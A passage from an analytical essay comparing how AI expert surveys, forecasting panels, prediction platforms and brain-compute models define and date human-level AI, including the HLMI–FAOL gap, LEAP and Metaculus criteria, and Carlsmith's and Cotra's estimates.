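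AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". It is enough that such machines "could be built".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which repeated most of the questions. Both definitions came with the same instructions to leave out work such as jury service and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

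The 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six venues, and 15% replied.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
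| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates from three points given by each person, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Müller and Bostrom's dates are instead the median of the respondents' answers.

The dates also vary with where researchers studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year difference is still much smaller than the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

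### Why the dates should nearly coincide

An occupation consists of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, writes notes, reassures frightened patients and decides whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can do all of a nurse's tasks and all those of every other occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps slightly earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation.

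By the same logic, anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 should give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then. But in 2023 the researchers who answered the FAOL question gave it only a 10% chance by 2037, and their average curve did not reach 50% until 2116.

Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But random assignment should make the two groups alike, and the groups were large, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023. Chance is very unlikely to have produced such a big gap in the same direction three times.

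Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what causes it. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people's answers changed only because the question described the event differently. If respondents took them to be different events, the gap reflects real beliefs about the future, but about something other than what the definitions describe.

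### Testing the explanations

The experiment cannot settle the matter by itself, because the two questions differed in more than their definitions. The HLMI question asked people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. Researchers who answered about FAOL might have allowed for a war or pandemic that would set science back.

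For this explanation to work, respondents would have to fear an enormous disruption. It implies that machines would probably be able to do all human work by 2047 without one, so the fear of disruption would have to keep the chance below 50% for another 69 years. Covid-19, by comparison, did not delay AI by decades. Respondents would also have had to allow for a disruption that their question did not mention. Answers about individual jobs, from the same set of questions, suggest that researchers did not expect science to stall. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and perform surgery by 2053.

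An earlier draft of the 2023 paper suggested two more possibilities, based on the team's experience of testing the questions, which AI Impacts does by having people think aloud as they take the survey. One is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and gave the date when machines would actually take over all jobs. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) does sound like something that has happened to the economy. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their RAND report, which describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents answering in a hurry could have misread the question in the same way.

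Misreading the instruction probably explains some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it. For that to be true, respondents must have expected employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years after machines could do every job better and for less money. Even electricity transformed American factories faster than that.

The other possibility is that respondents took "tasks" to mean work done at a computer and "occupations" to include physical work such as plumbing. In that case, the dates imply that after machines surpass people at all mental work, robots will need around 70 more years to match people at physical work, even with those machines helping to design the robots.

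The forecasts for individual jobs count against this. The 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to perform surgery, which takes exceptional manual skill, by 2053. They expected AI research to be automated much later, though it is a desk job, so the need for manual work can't be what made it seem so hard to automate. Grace and colleagues give median estimates for AI research of 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. So one group of AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2061, while another expected its own job to be automated sometime between 2096 and 2140.

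The questions that people answered first may have mattered more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Anyone who had just answered 2110 for that occupation could hardly give an earlier year for all occupations. The HLMI question did not make people look for hard cases. In 2016, most of the questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came after it.

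Respondents may also have read "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts intended. Grace meant the word to be so broad that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. In ordinary use, a task is something another person can specify and check, such as translating a page or finding a bug. Much of a senior job consists of deciding what the tasks should be, noticing when the plan has gone wrong and taking responsibility for the outcome. A researcher might reasonably expect machines to do every task they are given long before they can be trusted to decide what the tasks should be.

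A narrow reading of "task" and the effect of the example questions are the explanations that fit the evidence best, and both may contribute. Thinking about an actual surgeon or AI researcher reminds people of parts of the job that nobody would list as tasks. AI Impacts could test the effect of the examples by asking about the same occupations before the HLMI question. If the examples are responsible, the HLMI dates should move decades later. AI Impacts could also ask the same people both questions to find out whether they see any conflict between their answers.

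If the word "task" explains the gap between the two dates, they are useful for different purposes. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) then refers to something like an excellent assistant that can complete any well-defined assignment. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) is a better guide to when AI could run a company or a research programme without people.

The FAOL date is also the less reliable of the two. Between surveys, the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Part of the reason is that the FAOL date is so far away. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the probabilities for later years come from a curve fitted to those answers. For example, answers of 7%, 13% and 30% would produce a curve that reaches 50% after about 97 years,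 although the respondent gave no opinion about anything beyond 50 years. The fitting also assumes that every respondent thinks the event will happen eventually.

Extrapolation can exaggerate the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, but it cannot have created it. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance, which need much less extrapolation, were already ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

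### Asking for a year or for a probability

In a second experiment, AI Impacts kept the definition the same and varied the question format. Half the respondents answered fixed-probability questions, estimating the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, such as 50%. The other half answered fixed-year questions, estimating the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20.

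Researchers' forecasts should be the same whether they are asked for a year or a probability. Someone who names 2043 as the year with a 50% chance should, if asked in 2023 about the next 20 years, answer 50%. In practice, the answers of people asked for a probability imply later dates. In the 2023 survey, the group that named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, or 2040, while the group that gave probabilities reached it in 34 years, or 2057. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

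One possible reason is that asking for the year when HLMI has a 90% chance of existing suggests that it will almost certainly come. A sceptic asked instead for the probability of HLMI by each of three dates can give a low number for all of them. Grace and colleagues knew from earlier forecasting research that the two question forms produce different answers, but found no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They average the two, so the 2047 in most reports combines results of 2040 and 2057.

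Differences in the form of the question make surveys harder to compare. Müller and Bostrom used only the form that tends to give earlier dates. Their date of 2040 is 21 years earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061, but their easier definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Some of it probably comes from the form of the question, and more may come from their sample and the different way of combining answers.

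Changes over time are easier to trust, provided the questions stay the same. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Even the more cautious group in 2023 expected HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. AI Impacts hardly changed the wording between the two surveys, so the wording cannot explain the shift.

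In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. For something that could be called human-level AI, the same survey therefore supports a wait of 19 years using this extrapolation, 24 using the HLMI question and 93 using the FAOL question.

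### Combining the answers into 2073

In a 2024 analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of one event. Combining the 2023 survey answers about both gave a 50% chance of that event by 2073.

AI Impacts already averages the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers because there is no good reason to prefer either. If the choice between "task" and "occupation" is also an arbitrary choice of wording, it makes sense to average over that too. Anyone who quotes only the 2047 date leaves out several hundred researchers who answered the other question.

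The argument fails if respondents had two different events in mind. If they expected machines to do all well-defined tasks by 2047 and to run whole occupations by 2116, then 2073 is not a forecast of either event. The number is useful as a warning that 2047 is not the only date the survey supports, but it is less useful as a prediction because nobody knows whether respondents were forecasting the same thing.

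### "Human-level" against "high-level"

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They defined "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. The target is much easier than AI Impacts' HLMI because it leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people.

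Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the 2016 survey's respondents about "high-level" machine intelligence again. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The stricter target therefore got a date 16 years later than the looser one, but different people answered the two questions. The group that answered twice was also so small that the 14-year change in its forecast was not statistically significant.

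Zhang's respondents gave 2060 for AI that can do 90% of tasks, almost the same date that researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave for every task (2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one). The comparison is rough because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many questions. Still, there is no sign that lowering the threshold from every task to 90% of them brought the date forward, whereas asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by most of a century. Respondents seem to react more to the picture a question brings to mind than to the exact threshold.

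This suggests that careful definitions alone will not make surveys comparable. Muehlhauser's distinction between 95% and 70% of occupations matters a great deal for checking whether a forecast came true, but a respondent with about 15 minutes for the whole survey may hardly notice it.

### What the questions assume about human thinking

Müller and Bostrom explicitly based their definition on behaviour, and the AI Impacts definitions concern only the quality and price of work, so none of these definitions contains a claim about how people think. Block's lookup-table machine would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition if its table covered enough professions. It would fail the AI Impacts definitions only because the table would cost more than human workers.

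Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks, with 40%. But the experts' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

The AI Impacts definition of HLMI assumes that human ability divides into tasks. On that view, a machine that can do each part of a surgeon's work can do a surgeon's job. The later dates for FAOL may mean that many researchers disagree and think a competent person contributes something that a list of tasks leaves out.

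The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the meeting there that launched AI research, did refer to human thinking in their question. They asked when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results. In their own survey, only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing.

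The respondents and answer options differed, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast. But a machine could carry out most human professions without simulating every aspect of human intelligence, so a respondent could consistently expect the first by 2040 and the second never.

### How definitions change in the retelling

Most accounts of the AI Impacts surveys give only the HLMI date, and many also change what it refers to. A typical example is PYMNTS's October 2025 news story, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Its title refers to human-level intelligence, but the survey's definition requires a machine to do every task better than people and for less money. The story also presented the survey as newly released because a journal had just published it, although the researchers had answered it two years earlier.

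When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it used "human-level performance" as a label for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The phrase is easier to understand than either term, but it hides the difference between the two questions and the fact that each sets a standard above human level.

Sarma and colleagues made a more consequential change in their report's chapter on forecasting methods, where they attached Müller and Bostrom's wording, about doing most professions as well as a typical human, to the AI Impacts dates. The report's summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task. The chapter also presents the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as evidence of how strongly framing affects experts' answers.

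The later date for FAOL is puzzling only because the researchers were asked about every task. Under the wrong definition, AI would only have to match a typical person in most professions. That is far easier than beating workers in all of them, so it would be reasonable to expect FAOL decades later, and no framing effect would be needed to explain the gap.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and each of its human authors then checked every reference. The reference here and the 69-year gap are correct, but the definition comes from a different survey.

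## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms: definitions that must be judged true or false

Forecasting panels and prediction platforms score forecasts, so they need resolution criteria and someone to apply them. Resolution criteria are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The AI Impacts surveys can define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a sentence or two because nobody has to judge whether the researchers they survey were right.

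Without such rules, a forecast is hard to score even when the forecaster is willing to have it scored. Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, which makes predictions for the next twelve months and marks the previous year's. The October 2026 report marked two of the previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of its nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that the report does not define AGI. Benaich will have to choose a definition before marking the prediction, when he will already know which definitions would make it correct.

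### AGI by majority vote

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that answers monthly surveys about AI. Its members include computer scientists, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It also asked what year they expected this to happen, if it did.

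For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The reference human is a professional of 2025, so the standard stays the same even if professionals get better at their jobs by using AI. The 90% threshold applies within each occupation, so a system that could do 99% of the tasks in every other desk job but only 85% of an actuary's would fail.

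Testing a system directly against this definition would require comparing it with excellent professionals in every desk occupation on most of what they do. The institute avoids this by leaving the decision to a vote, which lets it keep a broad definition, but panellists then have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will need another five years to be convinced should answer 2045.

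The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because of the word "if", 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. A person who gave all the median answers would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which puts the year at about 2057. This figure is rough, since the median answers to separate questions may come from different people, but it is fairer than 2050 to compare with most other forecasts. Lee leaves out the condition and gives the panel's date as 2050.

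A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second, stricter version of the AGI question, which asks when a commercial system will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote mentions neither a cost limit nor a vote. Panellists more likely answered the detailed version, which the institute presents alongside the results, and the footnote may be a loose paraphrase. If they answered the stricter one, their dates refer to more capable machines than most readers will assume.

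### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first survey, in 2025, included another question about what panellists would say, and the institute misreported the answers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

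In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that these are different things. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may put the candidate's chance of winning at 80% or 90%.

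Suppose a panellist is almost certain that progress will be moderate, but knows that people can judge the same events differently. She might expect 20% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, 60% the moderate one and 20% the rapid one. She would then answer 20% for the rapid scenario, although she thinks there is hardly any chance that it will be the best description.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, replied that asking people to predict the panel's verdict allows the institute to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but a predicted vote share is still not a probability. The blogger titotal also explained the problem at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert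 expects to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI does not have this problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, whereas users of the forecasting platform Metaculus did not expect robots that could do household chores until mid-2032. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario of their own, and seeing three ambitious ones may have raised everyone's expectations. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that other people had objected that the slow scenario had already happened. Both sides may be right about how people read the slow scenario, which is a reason to include one with no progress at all, so that disagreements about what AI can already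 do don't get mixed up with forecasts of what it will do.

### An Atari game and a model Ferrari

Metaculus combines forecasts from its users, and it defines AGI by listing things that a machine must do. It has two such questions. The weaker, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), requires a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
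- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

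Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote the stronger question. It requires a single system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it with difficult questions, and can exchange text, images and audio with it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, by following instructions written for people, once it has suitable robotic hardware
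- average at least 90% on a large test of knowledge in many fields
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems, of the difficulty used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

The system must be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe its progress on the car, so four specialised programs merely bundled together wouldn't qualify.

Each question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Metaculus therefore needs judges too, but they have much less to decide than the LEAP panel. It is easier to agree on whether a robot has built a model car than on whether a machine can do 90% of an actuary's work.

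Metaculus has changed the rules of its question about the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, has an earlier wording that also required at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test. That minimum was gone by March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system that did very well in most subjects but very badly in one could pass under the new wording but not the old one. The change probably had little effect on the forecast, because the model car and the long Turing test look harder than the knowledge test.

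The table gives the median forecast for each question at different times.

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
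| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The stronger question's median was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, so most of the change came before the period this table covers. Since February 2025, the median has moved three and a half years later and then back by the same amount. In early December 2026, the Metaculus median was 15 April 2030.

In late October 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the weaker question had a median of 3 September 2027 and a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Taken literally, this means users saw a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. The stronger question's rules, at least, allow for this, because they set the resolution date at the first public description of a system, even if the judges rule on it later. Some of the 25% may also come from outdated forecasts. But for a target this near, part of the uncertainty is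 about how the judges will read the criteria.

The details of the Turing test items matter. In a March 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. Johnson, writing for the university, notes that they chose the actual humans much less often. Turing had forecast only that an average interrogator would be fooled at least 30% of the time. Both Metaculus questions still stayed open, because each has three other items and the stronger one gives hostile judges two hours for its Turing test.

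### Why checkable criteria tend to give earlier dates

Sarma and colleagues argue that a platform has to choose concrete, verifiable criteria, which narrow the definition. A narrower definition is easier to meet, so forecasts on such platforms will probably be earlier than those in surveys that use broader definitions.

The forecasts from mid-2026 fit this argument. In June, Metaculus users expected AGI in February 2033. A few weeks earlier, the LEAP experts had given 2050, or about 2057 after allowing for the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century. Metaculus' dates need almost no such adjustment, because its users can put probability on very late dates. In February 2025, they gave only a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199.

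The Metaculus date is earlier than the panel's, even though the Metaculus definition includes a physical task, building a model car, and the panel's does not. That task is a tiny part of what people do with their hands, and developers could train a robot specifically for it. As with chess, success at the test would not guarantee the broader ability it is meant to show.

Some of the gap may come from who is answering. Sarma and colleagues warn that the people who use these platforms may be technologists with unusual views. But the panel's superforecasters are also practised forecasters rather than AI researchers, and their date was only three years earlier than the experts'. This suggests that the definition accounts for much of the gap. Asking the same people both questions would test this.

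Narrow criteria can also delay a date, because the machine must meet every one of them. If no company builds a robot that assembles model cars, the stronger question could stay open long after AI has taken over most office work. The weaker question's limit on SAT exams in training data is an even bigger problem, because developers now train language models on a large part of the internet, which contains many old exams. A model that gets full marks might still not qualify.

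Criteria can also become impossible to judge if they rely on something outside the forecaster's control. A survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of its models manipulating people. In April that year, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers could not resolve the question.

### Does "every task" include physical work?

In that survey, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025 and to say when they expected HLMI. Half said by 2030. Two accounts of the survey differ on what the respondents were forecasting.

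The research group Epoch AI quotes almost the same definition as the AI Impacts surveys used, including the words "every task", and adds that this "seemingly" includes robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that HLMI meant AI being better than humans at "every cognitive task". It expands the abbreviation as "human-level" rather than "high-level" and does not mention cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped with both the survey and Epoch's analysis, so these differences probably don't come from unfamiliarity with the survey.

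Epoch's version is the better guide to the wording, because it is a quotation and the other is a summary. It does not include the word "cognitive", so read literally, it also requires machines to be better than people at physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. But the summary may describe what respondents had in mind. Most of the survey was about software, such as scores on programming and maths tests, and people who had just answered those questions could easily have been thinking of AI that works at a computer. If so, the 2030 forecast covers desk work but not physical work done by robots.

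A second edition of the survey, which closed in January 2026, asked about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, among other things.

### One invented system under four definitions

An invented example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that in 2032 a company begins selling a system for office work. In every desk occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on 92% of the non-physical tasks. It costs four times as much as the people who do those tasks. It cannot do physical work, even by controlling a robot. It passes the conversation, knowledge and programming items on Metaculus' lists.

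| Definition | Share of tasks | Cost | Physical skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts wording | Fails: must do every task | Fails: must be cheaper than people | Fails: physical tasks count | Not HLMI |
| LEAP panel | Passes: needs 90% in each desk job | Passes: limit is five times the human cost | Not required | AGI, once most panellists agree |
| Metaculus, stronger | Passes three of the four items | No limit | Fails: cannot build the car | Not AGI |
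| Metaculus, weaker | Depends on the Atari game and the SAT rule | No limit | Not required | Uncertain |

The system clearly meets only the panel's definition, although the recorded date could still be later than 2032. Some panellists might want more evidence about occupations that the company had hardly tested, or might feel that a system without a body doesn't deserve the name.

Metaculus's "weakly general" AI question is the least demanding but the hardest to settle. The ability to do an accountant's job doesn't show whether a machine can learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours, so the same system could qualify as AGI under the panel's definition and still fall short of Metaculus's weaker one.

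Now suppose the company adds a robot arm that can build the Ferrari, but the system can do only 60% of the tasks in each desk job. The system would then satisfy Metaculus' stronger question but not the panel's definition. Neither definition is a stricter version of the other, so you can't convert a date for one into a date for the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

If the company instead improved the original system so that it could do 100% of desk tasks at half the cost of paying people, the system would be HLMI according to the AI Futures Project's description of the 2025 survey, but not according to Epoch's.

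### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

No AGI question has resolved yet, but many forecasts about benchmarks (standard tests of AI) have. In the October 2026 comparison, Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

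Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths questions, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most panellists. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

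Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In the panel's 2025 report, a quarter of experts put the chance by 2040 at about 30%, and another quarter put it at about 81%.

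Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey did better, at least on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were a self-selected group who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, but even they predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual revenue.

Benchmark forecasts can be scored because each one names a test, a date and a number. A forecast of AGI by 2030 or 2050 cannot be scored until AGI arrives or the year passes. Todd's findings still give some reason to suspect that the same groups' AGI dates are too late, since people who underestimate AI on one question may well do so on another.

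Accurate benchmark forecasts are weaker evidence about when HLMI will arrive than they look. The AI Futures Project suggested that a naive reading of the 2025 survey would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030, because respondents were about right on benchmarks. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch explains that two people may agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores show about real work. Similarly, Todd underestimated the benchmarks, as most forecasters did, but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

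## Forecasts built on estimates of the brain

Some forecasters calculate when human-level AI will arrive, whereas surveys, panels and platforms collect people's judgements about it. These forecasters belong to the only tradition in AI forecasting that takes its central number from human biology. They estimate how much computing the human brain does, then work out when AI developers will be able to afford that much, or some multiple of it.

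### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes visual information. He assumed that the retina's function is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do the same with a billion (10⁹) calculations per second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the whole brain at between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use or numbers of cells and connections. The brain would then need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Moravec's figure for the retina may be too low, because it leaves out other functions such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light.

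Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. According to Muehlhauser, Moravec thought in 2009 that $1,000 would buy a computer equivalent to the brain in another 20 to 30 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also based forecasts on when hardware would match the brain.

A computer as powerful as the brain still needs the right software to match human intelligence. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and gave separate arguments that the software would follow, but Muehlhauser was not convinced. In 2015, AI Impacts described a version of Moravec's method by which computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour, yet nobody could rent a human-level AI. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but people still could not build tiny robots that find their own energy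 in the wild.

Muehlhauser also suspected that these forecasts had influenced the experts who answer surveys. If so, the rough agreement between early surveys and hardware extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How much computing is enough

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to produce a better estimate for Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

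Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to building a bridge when the only known example is an old brick one. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better designer might use fewer.

He gave most weight to a calculation based on the signals between brain cells:

- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
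- Each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second.
- Modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires gives the same range. Carlsmith guessed that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would not add much to the estimate, though he was less sure about learning.

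Carlsmith's other methods give less precise answers. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are much higher than Moravec's, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considered this weak evidence that his main range was too low. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy consumption, since physics sets the minimum energy needed for some kinds of computation. Finally, he looked briefly at how much information brain cells can send one another.

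In 2020 a V100, a chip for AI work that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's best guess was right, ten of them had enough raw speed to match a brain. Someone still had to produce the software, which in modern AI means training a neural network by running it an enormous number of times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games.

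### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of that training. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", but her model became the best-known forecast of its kind. To estimate when a developer would be able to afford to train a model that could transform society, she asked how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when somebody would be able to pay for them.

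Cotra based her answer to the first question on the brain. People disagree about what counts as "training" a brain, so she used several answers, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model gives the middle estimate for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
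| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

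The lifetime anchor treats a person's first 32 years as the training run. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in total. Cotra's figure is ten thousand times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also thought a low figure would imply that existing systems had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't. The unadjusted figure soon proved too low, since Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and it did not transform society.

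The evolution anchor treats the history of animals with neurons as one search for a design that works. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds is about 10,000 operations per second for each animal.

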